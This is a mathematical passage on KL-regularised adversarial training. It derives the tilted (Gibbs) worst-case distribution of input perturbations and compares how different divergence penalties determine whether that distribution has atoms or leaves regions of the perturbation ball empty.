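# Worst-case distributions under KL-regularised robust objectives

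## Adversarial training as a choice of distribution

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs do little harm. Neural networks often fail under changes too slight for a person to notice, and they fail outside the laboratory too. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) mentions stickers that mislead stop-sign recognition and eyeglasses designed to evade face recognition. For each training input, an imaginary adversary looks for a nearby input on which the model does badly, and the model then learns from that input instead of the original.

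In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary moves each input to a single worst point. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, proposed a version that uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to penalise the adversary for departing from a spread-out distribution of perturbations. The adversary's best choice is then a density that covers everything within its reach. They concluded from this spreading that their method is well suited to defence against perturbations such as white noise. Judging that conclusion requires writing the adversary's problem in terms of distributions from the start.

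### The highest loss in a ball

Let $x$ be an input, for instance the pixel values of an image listed as a vector of $d$ numbers, and let $f(z)$ be the model's loss at an input $z$: a number that is large when the model predicts badly. The loss also depends on the true label, which the adversary may not change, and on the model's parameters $\theta$, which appear as a subscript where they matter. The *perturbation ball* $B_\rho(x)$ is the set of all $z$ with $\|z-x\|\le\rho$, in some stated norm. Under the maximum norm no pixel may change by more than $\rho$; under the Euclidean norm the limit applies to the length of the whole change. Adversarial training is the problem

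$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P}\Big[\max_{z\in B_\rho(x)} f_\theta(z)\Big],$$

where $\hat P$ is the data distribution, which in practice gives weight $1/n$ to each of $n$ training inputs. The formula reads from the inside out: find the highest loss in the ball around each input, average over the data, then choose the parameters that make the average small. The adversary moves second and knows the model.

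The inner maximum is the hard part to compute. If the loss were concave over the ball, gradient ascent would reach the global maximum, but neural-network losses are seldom concave. Wang and colleagues plot a loss built from a three-layer network with a single input, with $x=0$ and $\rho=5$, and even this curve has many local maxima where gradient ascent would stop. In one dimension, one can instead evaluate the loss on a fine grid, and they use $10^4$ points. An equally fine grid in $d$ dimensions needs $10^{4d}$ points.

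*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network, whose units compute $\max(0,\cdot)$ of a weighted sum, within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore do it for every network unless P = NP. A ReLU network is linear on each of a finite number of pieces of its input space, so one can in principle find the maximum by checking every piece. But with $\ell$ layers, $n$ units in each hidden layer and $d$ inputs, the bound on the number of pieces grows like $n^{(\ell-1)d}$, which is $10^{30}$ for two layers, a thousand units and ten inputs. The paper also shows that this enumeration is essentially the best general method, given a standard conjecture in complexity theory. These results concern the hardest networks, and a particular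 trained network may well be easier.

Practitioners therefore approximate. The fast gradient sign method replaces the loss near $x$ by its linear approximation $f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot(z-x)$. On a maximum-norm ball the best $z$ for a linear function is easy to find, since every coordinate should move the full distance $\rho$ in whichever direction raises the function:

$$z = x+\rho\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x)).$$

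*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this as a one-step attempt at the inner maximum and recommends projected gradient descent, a stronger attack that takes many small steps of the same kind and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. Wang and colleagues point out that the linear approximation may be poor once $\rho$ is moderate or large, and that neither attack is guaranteed to find the global maximum. Both are *point attacks*, meaning that each run sends an input to one chosen point.

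### Transport plans

The data distribution $\hat P$ puts mass $1/n$ on each of the $n$ training inputs, and the adversary can move all the mass at an input to one point or spread it over several. A *transport plan* $\gamma$ is a joint distribution of pairs $(x,z)$ that records how much of the mass at $x$ goes to $z$. Its first marginal, the distribution of $x$, must be $\hat P$ because the adversary cannot create or destroy data. The plan must also satisfy $\|z-x\|\le\rho$ with probability one, because no mass may move further than $\rho$. The second marginal, the distribution $P$ of $z$, is what the model faces after the attack.

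The second condition amounts to a limit on a distance between distributions. A *Wasserstein distance* measures the least cost of moving the mass of one distribution so that it becomes another. In the infinity-Wasserstein distance the cost of a plan is the furthest that any of its mass travels, apart from a set of probability zero:

$$W_\infty(\hat P,P)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,z)\sim\gamma}\|z-x\| ,$$

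with the infimum over all plans that turn $\hat P$ into $P$. More familiar Wasserstein distances average the cost, as in the definition that Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, use. The two can differ widely. An attack that moves one input in a hundred by $10\rho$ and leaves the rest alone has an average displacement of $0.1\rho$, yet it breaks the infinity constraint by a factor of ten. Kim and Kwon express the same hard limit as a price list: transport is free up to the budget and infinitely expensive beyond it, and a change of label is infinitely expensive at any distance.

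Adversarial training can now take a second form, in which the adversary chooses a distribution:

$$\max_{P:\ W_\infty(\hat P,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[f(z)]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P}\Big[\max_{z\in B_\rho(x)}f(z)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the inner part of the original problem. The left cannot exceed it, since however the adversary scatters the mass of one input, the average loss over the scattered mass is at most the highest loss in the ball. The left also reaches it, by sending every input to a point of highest loss. The proof in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) rests on a proposition of Staib and Jegelka, and Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, work out the conditions with some care. They compare an adversary who must use a fixed map from inputs to perturbed inputs, one who may draw $z$ at random once $x$ is known, and one who may choose any $P$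 within the infinity-Wasserstein limit. The later adversaries have more freedom, so they do at least as well. For every upper semicontinuous loss, a class that includes all continuous ones, they do no better: the three risks coincide, and a deterministic map attains the common value. The liberty to randomise is worth nothing to this adversary. (Where several points tie for the highest loss it costs nothing either.)

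### One input's mass and everyone's

A plan factors as $\gamma(x,z)=\hat P(x)\,q_x(z)$, where $\hat P$ is the data distribution and $q_x$ is the distribution of the perturbed input $z$ given the input $x$. The average of the $q_x$ over the data is $P$, the distribution of all perturbed inputs together. The distributions $q_x$ and $P$ are easy to confuse, but a statement that is true of one can be false of the other.

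Take two training inputs on a line, at 0 and 1, with the same label and $\rho=0.6$. One adversary sends 0 to 0.4 and 1 to 0.6. Another sends 0 to 0.6 and 1 to 0.4. Both respect the radius and leave half the mass at each of 0.4 and 0.6, so $P$ and the expected loss are identical even though the two adversaries send each input to different points. Now suppose that the data fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and that the adversary shifts every input to the right by exactly $\rho$. The perturbed inputs fill the interval from $\rho$ to $1+\rho$ evenly, so $P$ is smooth even though each $q_x$ is a single point. A smooth $P$ is therefore not evidence that the adversary spreads each input over many points. That inference is safer with a finite training set, because point attacks on $n$ inputs leave at most $n$ occupied points, so a smooth $P$ has to come from smooth $q_x$.

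Wang and colleagues call the maximising $P$ the *worst-case distribution*. The spreading that needs explaining occurs in $q_x$, which is the same as $P$ for a single training input.

### Densities, divergence and noise

A distribution has a *density* if there is a function whose integral over any region is the probability of that region. Such a distribution is called *absolutely continuous*, and it gives every single point probability zero. A *point mass*, or Dirac distribution, puts probability one on a single point; a point attack makes $q_x$ a point mass. Some distributions are neither, such as the uniform distribution on the surface of a three-dimensional ball, which gives every single point probability zero but has no density in the surrounding space because the surface has no volume.

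The *support* of a distribution is the smallest closed set that carries all its probability. A distribution has *full support* relative to a reference if its density is positive wherever the reference density is. Absolute continuity is a weaker condition. A distribution whose density is positive only on a small part of the perturbation ball is absolutely continuous but does not have full support.

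The KL divergence of a distribution $q$ from a reference $\nu$ is the average, under $q$, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\nu)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\Big[\log\frac{q(z)}{\nu(z)}\Big].$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when $q=\nu$, positive otherwise, and infinite if $q$ puts mass where $\nu$ has none. For two outcomes a hand calculation suffices. Let $\nu$ be a fair coin, and let $q$ give the outcomes probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Then

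$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\nu)=0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.529-0.161=0.368\ \text{nats}.$$

If $q$ is certain of the first outcome and the reference is a fair coin, the KL divergence of $q$ from the reference is $\log 2\approx 0.693$ nats. If the two distributions are swapped, the divergence is infinite. The order of the arguments therefore matters, and in the adversary's problem the distribution the adversary chooses, $q$, always comes first.

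*White noise* is a random perturbation $z-x$ with zero mean and uncorrelated components of equal variance, drawn without regard to the model's loss. The usual example is Gaussian noise with the same variance in every pixel, though it falls outside any ball of finite radius with positive probability. Drawing $z$ uniformly from a Euclidean ball of radius $\rho$ centred at $x$ also gives white noise, with variance $\rho^2/(d+2)$ in each component. White noise need not have a density. For example, adding $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ to each pixel by a separate fair coin toss gives white noise that reaches only $2^d$ points.

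### The penalised objective

Wang and colleagues keep the radius and subtract a penalty. They first fix a reference plan $\gamma_0(x,z)=\hat P(x)\,\nu_x(z)$, in which $\nu_x$, the *reference distribution*, is uniform on $B_\rho(x)$: each heap of sand spreads evenly over its ball, whatever the loss. For a fixed model the adversary then solves

$$\sup_{\gamma}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\gamma}[f(z)]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma\,\|\,\gamma_0)\Big\},$$

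over plans with first marginal $\hat P$ and $\|z-x\|\le\rho$. The *penalty weight* $\eta>0$ is the loss that the adversary gives up per nat of divergence from the reference. Their definition admits a whole family of divergences, of which KL is one member. Training still minimises the adversary's optimal value over $\theta$.

The penalty compares plans, and both plans have the same first marginal. The factor $\hat P(x)$ cancels from the density ratio, which leaves $q_x(z)/\nu_x(z)$, so the divergence between the plans is the average over the data of $\mathrm{KL}(q_x\,\|\,\nu_x)$. The whole problem accordingly breaks into one problem for each input, as Wang and colleagues set out in slides for a 2024 talk:

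$$\sup_{q_x}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_x}[f(z)]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q_x\,\|\,\nu_x)\Big\}.$$

The radius no longer needs a separate constraint, since any mass outside the ball lies where $\nu_x$ has none and makes the penalty infinite.

The reference is a distribution around each input rather than the data distribution, which matters because a distribution at finite KL divergence from the empirical distribution of $n$ training inputs can only reweight those inputs, not perturb them. Ho-Nguyen and Wright remark that robustness to divergence-based changes of the data distribution seems to have no strong theoretical connection with adversarial training, whereas Wasserstein robustness, which lets mass leave the observed points, has a close one. In the penalised objective, transport determines where mass may go, and the KL term penalises how it is distributed there.

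*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) had earlier reached nearly the same formula by using an entropy reward. It also lets the adversary choose a distribution of perturbations for each input, and it adds the reward $-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_x}[\log q_x(z)]$ because the distribution would otherwise degenerate into a point mass. On a ball of volume $V$ the uniform density is $1/V$, so $\mathrm{KL}(q_x\,\|\,\nu_x)$ equals $\log V$ minus the entropy of $q_x$. Rewarding entropy is therefore equivalent, up to a constant, to penalising divergence from the uniform distribution, and the same $q_x$ maximises both objectives.

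Suppose the ball contains only two points, with losses 1 and 0, the reference distribution gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\eta = 0.5$. The adversary's score is the expected loss minus $\eta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. Matching the reference incurs no penalty and scores 0.5. Always choosing the point with loss 1 gives an expected loss of 1 and a penalty of $0.5\times0.693$, for a score of 0.653. Choosing it with probability 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.9 and a penalty of $0.5\times0.368$, for a score of 0.716. The mixture scores higher even though the penalty for always choosing the point with loss 1 is finite.

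The optimal $q_x$ has positive density everywhere in the ball, even where the loss is lowest and the adversary has least to gain. The KL penalty prevents the adversary from putting all the mass on the point of highest loss, because the uniform density gives any single point probability zero and the penalty on a point mass is infinite. That alone does not explain why $q_x$ covers the whole ball. The adversary could spread the mass evenly over a region around the peak with one millionth of the ball's volume. The KL divergence would then be $\log 10^6\approx13.8$ nats, and the resulting penalty would be small for a small enough $\eta$.

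## Deriving the worst-case distribution with and without the KL penalty

Fix one input $x$, and write $q$ for $q_x$ and $\nu$ for $\nu_x$. The penalised adversary then maximises the score

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_q[f]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\nu).$$

The ordinary adversary maximises the first term alone.

### Without the penalty: a point is always good enough

The expected loss is linear in $q$. If the adversary draws from $q_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and from $q_2$ otherwise, the expected loss is $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q_1}[f]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{q_2}[f]$, which cannot exceed the larger of the two expectations. Every distribution is a mixture of point masses, so none gives a higher expected loss than the best point mass.

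The same reasoning gives all the solutions. Let $M$ be the highest loss in the ball. The shortfall $M-f(z)$ is never negative, so its average under $q$ is zero only if $f(z)=M$ with probability one. The optimal distributions are therefore exactly those that put all their mass on points of highest loss. If there is one such point, the point attack is the only solution. For $f(z)=|z|$ on $[-1,1]$ there are two, and the adversary may divide the mass between $-1$ and $1$ in any proportion. If the loss is constant over the ball, every distribution on it is optimal, including the uniform one.

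This assumes that some point in the ball attains the highest loss, which is true for every upper semicontinuous loss on a closed, bounded ball. With continuous data, the map from each input to its chosen point must also be measurable, and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses a selection theorem to obtain such a map. To show that no distribution gives a higher average loss, the survey replaces the hard limit with a penalty on mass moved farther than $\rho$, then increases the penalty until moving mass that far no longer raises the objective. Pydi and Jog find that the adversary's best value is still the average of the highest losses for the wider class of upper semi-analytic losses, but their theorem does not provide a map that attains it.

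Penalising the distance that mass moves does not make the adversary spread it out. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) the adversary's objective contains a squared Wasserstein distance, and a deterministic map still produces a worst-case distribution. This is because the objective is again linear in the transport plan. The squared distance is the least average of $\|z-x\|^2$ over plans, so an adversary penalised by $\lambda$ times that distance maximises the average of $f(z)-\lambda\|z-x\|^2$. With $f(z)=z$, $x=0$ and $\lambda=1$, the maximum of $z-z^2$ is at $z=0.5$, so the penalty limits how far the mass moves, but all of it still goes to one point.

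Forbidding point masses does not produce a spread-out optimum either, because that requires a penalty that grows as the mass concentrates. Suppose $f(z)=z$ on $[-1,1]$ and $q$ must have a density. The uniform distribution on $[1-w,1]$ has expected value $1-w/2$, so the adversary can always improve by narrowing the interval but never reaches 1, and no optimal distribution exists. The survey describes the same failure when the adversary faces a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the adversary must also keep a density relative to the original distribution, and the loss varies continuously under that distribution, no distribution attains the supremum.

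### With the penalty: density ratio and Lagrangian

Wang and colleagues prove a duality theorem for a family of such costs. Each member comes from a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$, and the cost is the average of $\phi(r(z))$ under the reference, where

$$r(z)=\frac{q(z)}{\nu(z)}$$

is the density ratio. Their entropic example takes $\phi(t)=t\log t-t+1$. The ratio always averages to one under $\nu$, so the terms $-t+1$ average to zero and the cost is the KL divergence as already defined. Their only purpose is to give $\phi$ the simple derivative $\log t$.

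The problem splits by input, as before, provided that $z$ has a well-defined conditional distribution given $x$, which is always so in Euclidean space. A distribution without a density relative to $\nu$ has infinite cost, so the adversary loses nothing by choosing a ratio $r$ in place of $q$:

$$\sup_{r\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[f\,r-\eta\,\phi(r)\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\nu[r]=1 .$$

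The constraint couples all the points of the ball, because density added in one place must come from another. A Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ removes the coupling by putting a price on density:

$$L(r,\mu)=\mu+\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(f-\mu)\,r-\eta\,\phi(r)\big].$$

When $r$ averages to one, $L(r,\mu)$ equals the score whatever $\mu$ is. The maximum of $L$ over all non-negative $r$, feasible or otherwise, is therefore an upper bound on every score. And that maximum is easy to find, because each $z$ now has a problem of its own: choose a number $t\ge0$ to maximise $(f(z)-\mu)\,t-\eta\,\phi(t)$. The derivative, $f(z)-\mu-\eta\log t$, vanishes at

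$$t=\exp\!\Big(\frac{f(z)-\mu}{\eta}\Big),$$

and substituting this back gives the maximum $\eta\,(t-1)$. For every $\mu$, then,

$$\sup_q J(q)\ \le\ \mu+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{f-\mu}{\eta}\Big)\Big]-\eta .$$

The tightest bound comes from the $\mu$ at which the derivative of the right-hand side is zero, and that happens when $\mathbb{E}_\nu[\exp((f-\mu)/\eta)]=1$. This is precisely the condition that the ratio found above averages to one. So at this $\mu$ the ratio is feasible and its score equals the bound, which proves it optimal. Solving the condition for $\mu$ gives $\eta\log\mathbb{E}_\nu[\exp(f/\eta)]$. The other two terms of the bound cancel there, so the multiplier is also the value of the problem:

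$$\psi(x)=\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{f(z)}{\eta}\Big)\Big],\qquad q^*(z)=\nu(z)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{f(z)-\psi(x)}{\eta}\Big).$$

The distribution $q^*$, called the *tilted distribution*, is the reference density multiplied by $\exp(f/\eta)$ and rescaled to integrate to one. Its value $\psi$ is the *soft worst-case loss*. The adversary raises the density above the reference where the loss exceeds $\psi$ and lowers it where the loss is below $\psi$. Across points with equal reference density, each increase of $\eta$ in the loss multiplies the density under $q^*$ by $e\approx2.718$.

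We can check this result on the two-point example from the previous section, which has losses 1 and 0, a fair-coin reference and $\eta=0.5$. The tilted distribution gives the point with loss 1 a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1)\approx0.881$, and $\psi=0.5\log\big((e^2+1)/2\big)\approx0.717$. The mixture tried there gave that point a probability of 0.9, and its penalised objective was less than 0.001 below $\psi$.

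For a whole data set, the worst-case distribution $P^*$ is the average of the tilted distributions around the training inputs. Each tilted distribution has its own normalising constant, so every input keeps its share $1/n$ of the mass, and the adversary cannot move that mass from an input with harmless surroundings to a more vulnerable one. Training therefore minimises the average of $\psi(x)$ over the data, with the logarithm taken separately for each input. Where the logarithm appears depends on what the adversary is free to change. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) let an entropy-regularised adversary shift weight between groups of training prompts, so the log of an average exponential is taken across the groups.

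### A second proof, by an exact identity

The tilted distribution also admits a proof without multipliers. By its definition,

$$\log\frac{q^*(z)}{\nu(z)}=\frac{f(z)-\psi(x)}{\eta}.$$

Take any $q$ with a density relative to $\nu$, and write $\log(q/\nu)$ as $\log(q/q^*)+\log(q^*/\nu)$. Averaging under $q$ and multiplying by $\eta$ gives

$$\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\nu)=\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)+\mathbb{E}_q[f]-\psi(x),$$

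or, after rearrangement,

$$J(q)=\psi(x)-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

A candidate's score is the best possible score minus $\eta$ times the candidate's divergence from the tilted distribution $q^*$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $q^*$ is the unique optimum. Without the penalty, ties for the maximum of $f$ gave the adversary many solutions. With the penalty, the adversary has exactly one solution for $f(z)=|z|$ and a uniform reference, a symmetric density that peaks equally at both ends.

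Mathematicians usually call this the Donsker–Varadhan or Gibbs variational principle, and $q^*$ a Gibbs measure. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) describes it as essentially Gibbs' own principle from statistical physics in modern terms, and *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves the finite case in one line with the identity above. The principle also appears in decision theory with the signs reversed. In *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026), the minimising distribution balances low expected utility against a penalty for diverging from a reference, and any other candidate's objective value exceeds the minimum by the penalty weight times a KL divergence from the optimum. Many textbook statements give only the inequality $J(q)\le\psi$. The equality is useful because it gives the exact shortfall of every suboptimal choice, and the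 case $q=\nu$ leads to a bound on the loss under random noise. *Information from coincidences* (2026) makes a similar case for the exact form and calls the extra term a "misspecification penalty".

In the two-point example, the distribution that always picks the point with loss 1 has a divergence of $-\log0.881\approx0.127$ nats from the tilted distribution. The identity gives it a score of $0.717-0.5\times0.127\approx0.653$, which matches the earlier direct calculation.

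According to *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026), the formula for $\psi$ requires the average of $\exp(f/\eta)$ under the reference distribution to be finite, and the tilted distribution attains the supremum if the average of $|f|\exp(f/\eta)$ is also finite. A continuous loss is bounded on a closed ball, so both conditions hold there for every $\eta>0$. They can fail only when the reference distribution has unbounded support.

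Full support also requires that the loss is never minus infinity. *Information on trajectories* (2026) states the principle with a general non-negative factor $g$ in place of $\exp(f/\eta)$, and the optimal distribution is then supported only where $g$ is positive. When $g = \exp(f/\eta)$, the tilted density is therefore zero wherever the loss $f$ is minus infinity. The usual training losses are never negative, so this exception does not arise in practice.

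### Why there are no atoms

The formula for $q^*$ shows that the adversary spreads out its probability in two senses. First, $q^*$ has no *atoms*, which are single points with positive probability, and second, it leaves no region empty. A distribution can have one of these properties without the other.

Suppose $q$ puts mass $m$ on a region to which the reference gives probability $\varepsilon$. If one records only whether $z$ fell inside the region, the divergence cannot rise, so

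$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\nu)\ \ge\ m\log\frac{m}{\varepsilon}+(1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

As the region shrinks around a point with $m$ fixed, the first term grows without limit, by $m\log10$ nats for every tenfold reduction in $\varepsilon$. For $m=0.01$ that is only 0.023 nats each time, but putting even one per cent of the mass on a single point still makes the KL penalty infinite. The gain in expected loss cannot offset this, because it can never exceed the highest loss minus the current average.

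This conclusion applies to every distribution with a finite score, including very bad ones, so it reveals little about how the adversary optimises. It also depends on the reference. In the two-point example, where the reference is a fair coin, putting all the mass on one point incurs only a finite KL penalty. The adversary still does better with a mixture, so something other than an infinite penalty must keep the mass spread over both points.

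### Why no region is empty

An adversary who spreads all the mass over a millionth of the ball also pays a finite cost. To see why this is never optimal, let $q$ leave some region $A$ empty although the reference gives it probability $\varepsilon>0$. Take a fraction $\delta$ of the mass and distribute it over $A$ in proportion to the reference. If the average loss in $A$ is lower than the average under $q$ by $D$, the expected loss falls by $\delta D$. The old and new mass do not overlap, so the new divergence can be worked out exactly, and the score changes by

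$$-\delta D+\eta\Big[\delta\log\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}+\delta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\nu)-(1-\delta)\log(1-\delta)\Big].$$

The last two terms in the bracket are never negative. The change is therefore at least $\delta\,\big(\eta\log(\varepsilon/\delta)-D\big)$, which is positive whenever

$$\delta<\varepsilon\,e^{-D/\eta}.$$

So the adversary always gains by moving some mass into the empty region, however harmless the region is and however small $\eta$ is.

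The gain comes from the slope of $t\log t$ at zero, which is minus infinity. At a density ratio of 0.01 the slope of $\phi$ is about $-4.6$, and at one millionth it is about $-13.8$. As a region empties, the reduction in penalty per unit of mass returned to it eventually exceeds any fixed shortfall in loss. Wang and colleagues use the same infinite slope in one of their proofs to show that every weight in the adversary's distribution is positive. A divergence whose $\phi$ has a finite slope at zero does not guarantee this, even if it excludes atoms.

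The KL penalty makes the adversary put some mass everywhere, but the amount can be exponentially small. With $D=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the inequality for $\delta$ limits the fraction of mass moved in this argument to less than $e^{-10}$, about 1 part in 22,000.

### A linear loss on an interval

All of this can be worked out by hand for $f(z)=z$ on $[-1,1]$, with $x=0$, $\rho=1$ and a uniform reference of density $1/2$. The reference average of the exponential is

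$$\frac12\int_{-1}^{1}e^{z/\eta}\,dz=\eta\sinh(1/\eta),$$

which gives

$$\psi=\eta\log\big(\eta\sinh(1/\eta)\big),\qquad q^*(z)=\frac{e^{z/\eta}}{2\eta\sinh(1/\eta)},\qquad \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[z]=\coth(1/\eta)-\eta .$$

At $\eta=1$ the tilt is gentle, with the density rising from 0.157 at the left end to 1.157 at the right, against 0.5 for the reference. The expected loss is 0.313 and the divergence is 0.152 nats, so $\psi=0.313-0.152=0.161$. The region where $z$ is negative holds 27 per cent of the mass, whereas the unpenalised adversary would put all the mass at $z=1$.

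At $\eta=0.1$ departures from the reference are ten times cheaper. The expected loss rises to 0.900, the divergence to 1.996 nats and $\psi$ to 0.700. The unpenalised value is 1. Of the missing 0.3, the adversary gives up 0.1 by not placing all the mass at the right end and pays the other 0.2 as penalty. Some alternatives show what the tilted shape achieves:

| Adversary's choice at $\eta=0.1$ | Expected loss | KL divergence (nats) | Score |
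|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniform on $[-1,1]$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform on $[0.99,1]$ | 0.995 | 5.298 | 0.465 |
| Uniform on $[0.8,1]$ | 0.900 | 2.303 | 0.670 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.900 | 1.996 | 0.700 |
| Point mass at 1 | 1 | infinite | minus infinity |

The narrow block on $[0.99,1]$ has an expected loss within 0.005 of the highest possible loss, but it scores far below the tilted distribution because confining the mass to one two-hundredth of the interval gives a divergence of $\log200$ nats. Halving the block would add 0.0025 to the expected loss but 0.069 to the penalty. Having no mass elsewhere also lowers the block's score slightly. If the adversary moves one per cent of its mass out of the block and spreads it evenly over the rest of the interval, the expected loss drops to 0.985, but the divergence drops to 5.189 nats and the score rises from 0.465 to 0.466.

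The block on $[0.8,1]$ is a fairer comparison. A block of width $w$ at the right end scores $1-w/2-\eta\log(2/w)$, which is greatest at $w=2\eta$, so this is the best such block at this penalty weight. Its expected loss is exactly 0.9, and the tilted distribution's is the same to eight decimal places. The difference of 0.031 in score therefore comes entirely from the divergence from the reference, which is 0.307 nats smaller for the tilted distribution than for the block.

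The tilted distribution has positive density even in the part of the interval that the block leaves empty, but the density falls steeply as $z$ decreases. At $\eta=0.1$ it is 10 at $z=1$ and about $2\times10^{-8}$ at $z=-1$, a ratio of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. The top tenth of the interval holds 86 per cent of the mass, and the entire lower half holds $1/(e^{10}+1)$, about 1 part in 22,000. Wang and colleagues observe the same thing in their neural-network example, where the support of the KL solution is the whole domain but the density over most of it can be tiny. In the linear example, a sample of a thousand perturbations from the worst-case distribution would contain no negative value with probability 0.96, whereas uniform noise on the same interval is negative half the time.

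## Choosing the divergence: full support, partial support or atoms

The KL worst-case distribution has no atoms and puts mass on every part of the ball. These properties come from different features of $\phi(t)=t\log t-t+1$, and many other divergences have only one of the properties or neither. Wang and colleagues nevertheless claim, without restricting $\phi$, that the worst-case distribution in their formulation is absolutely continuous and spreads each input over the entire ball. Both parts of the claim hold for only one of their five worked examples, KL.

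### Slopes at zero and at infinity

The Lagrangian argument for KL carries over to a general convex $\phi$: at each point $z$ the adversary chooses the density ratio $t\ge0$ that maximises $(f(z)-\mu)\,t-\eta\,\phi(t)$, where $\mu$ is again the price of density. A small increase in $t$ earns $f(z)-\mu$ per unit and costs $\eta\,\phi'(t)$. Because $\phi$ is convex, its slope can only rise with $t$, between the limits

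$$s_0=\lim_{t\downarrow0}\phi'(t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_\infty=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\phi(t)}{t}.$$

The lower limit $s_0$ determines whether the worst-case distribution can leave a region empty. The best ratio at $z$ is zero when $f(z)-\mu\le\eta s_0$, because the marginal gain from adding density there is then no larger than the marginal penalty. If $s_0=-\infty$, no finite loss is low enough to meet this condition.

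The upper limit $s_\infty$ determines whether there can be atoms. Suppose the adversary spreads mass $m$ evenly over a region of reference probability $\varepsilon$. The region contributes $\varepsilon\,\phi(m/\varepsilon)$ to the divergence, which equals $m\,\phi(t)/t$ with $t=m/\varepsilon$. As the region shrinks to a point, this contribution tends to $m\,s_\infty$, which is infinite for KL. When $s_\infty$ is finite, an atom adds only a finite penalty, and the adversary's gain from the atom may outweigh it.

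Whether the adversary does place mass where the reference has none depends on the loss. Let $M$ again be the highest loss in the ball. The multiplier $\mu$ must be at least $M-\eta s_\infty$, because below that level an extra unit of mass near the maximum would add more than $\mu$ to the penalised objective, however much density was already there. Sometimes the optimal density ratios at this lowest $\mu$ still average less than one under the reference. The remaining mass then goes to points of highest loss, the only places where an extra unit adds exactly $\mu$.

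Nguyen and Westerhout (2026), in *Closed-form solutions to some generalized variational inference problems*, prove the favourable half of this for the same problem with the signs reversed. If $s_\infty$ is infinite and the loss, in the adversary's sign convention, is bounded above and has a finite average under the reference distribution, then there is exactly one optimal distribution, and it has a density. Their formula for the density has a branch equal to zero, which disappears when $s_0=-\infty$.

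| | $s_\infty$ infinite: no atoms | $s_\infty$ finite: atoms possible |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0=-\infty$: no empty regions | KL | Reverse KL, squared Hellinger |
| $s_0$ finite: empty regions possible | Quadratic | Total variation |

Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,q)$, has $\phi(t)=-\log t+t-1$. The quadratic penalty of Wang and colleagues has $\phi(t)=\tfrac12(t^2-1)$, and squared Hellinger has $\phi(t)=(\sqrt t-1)^2$. Adding a multiple of $t-1$ to $\phi$ shifts both slopes by the same constant but leaves the divergence unchanged, so the table depends only on whether the slopes are finite.

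KL has an unusual position here. Wang and colleagues note that the entropic and quadratic penalties both belong to the Cressie–Read family of power divergences, and they suggest exploring its other members. In the parametrisation that Nguyen and Westerhout give, the slope is

$$\phi_\gamma'(t)=\frac{t^{\gamma-1}-1}{\gamma-1},$$

with KL as the limit $\gamma\to1$, the quadratic penalty at $\gamma=2$ and reverse KL at $\gamma=0$. For every $\gamma>1$ the slope at zero is $-1/(\gamma-1)$, which is finite, so regions can empty. For every $\gamma<1$ the slope at infinity is $1/(1-\gamma)$, also finite, so atoms can form. KL is therefore the only member of the family that excludes both. Outside the family there are others. Nguyen and Westerhout treat a weighted sum of KL and reverse KL, whose slope $a\log t+b(1-1/t)$ is infinite at both ends. At low density the term $-b/t$ dominates, so the density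 falls roughly in proportion to the reciprocal of the shortfall in loss, far more slowly than the exponential decline under KL alone.

### One loss, six penalties

We can compute every worst case by hand if $\eta=0.1$ and the loss values are uniform on $[0,1]$ under the reference, as they are for $f(z)=(1+z)/2$ on $[-1,1]$ with a uniform reference.

For KL, $\psi=0.1\log\big(0.1(e^{10}-1)\big)\approx0.770$. The density ratio falls from 10 at the highest loss to 0.00045 at the lowest, and it is positive throughout.

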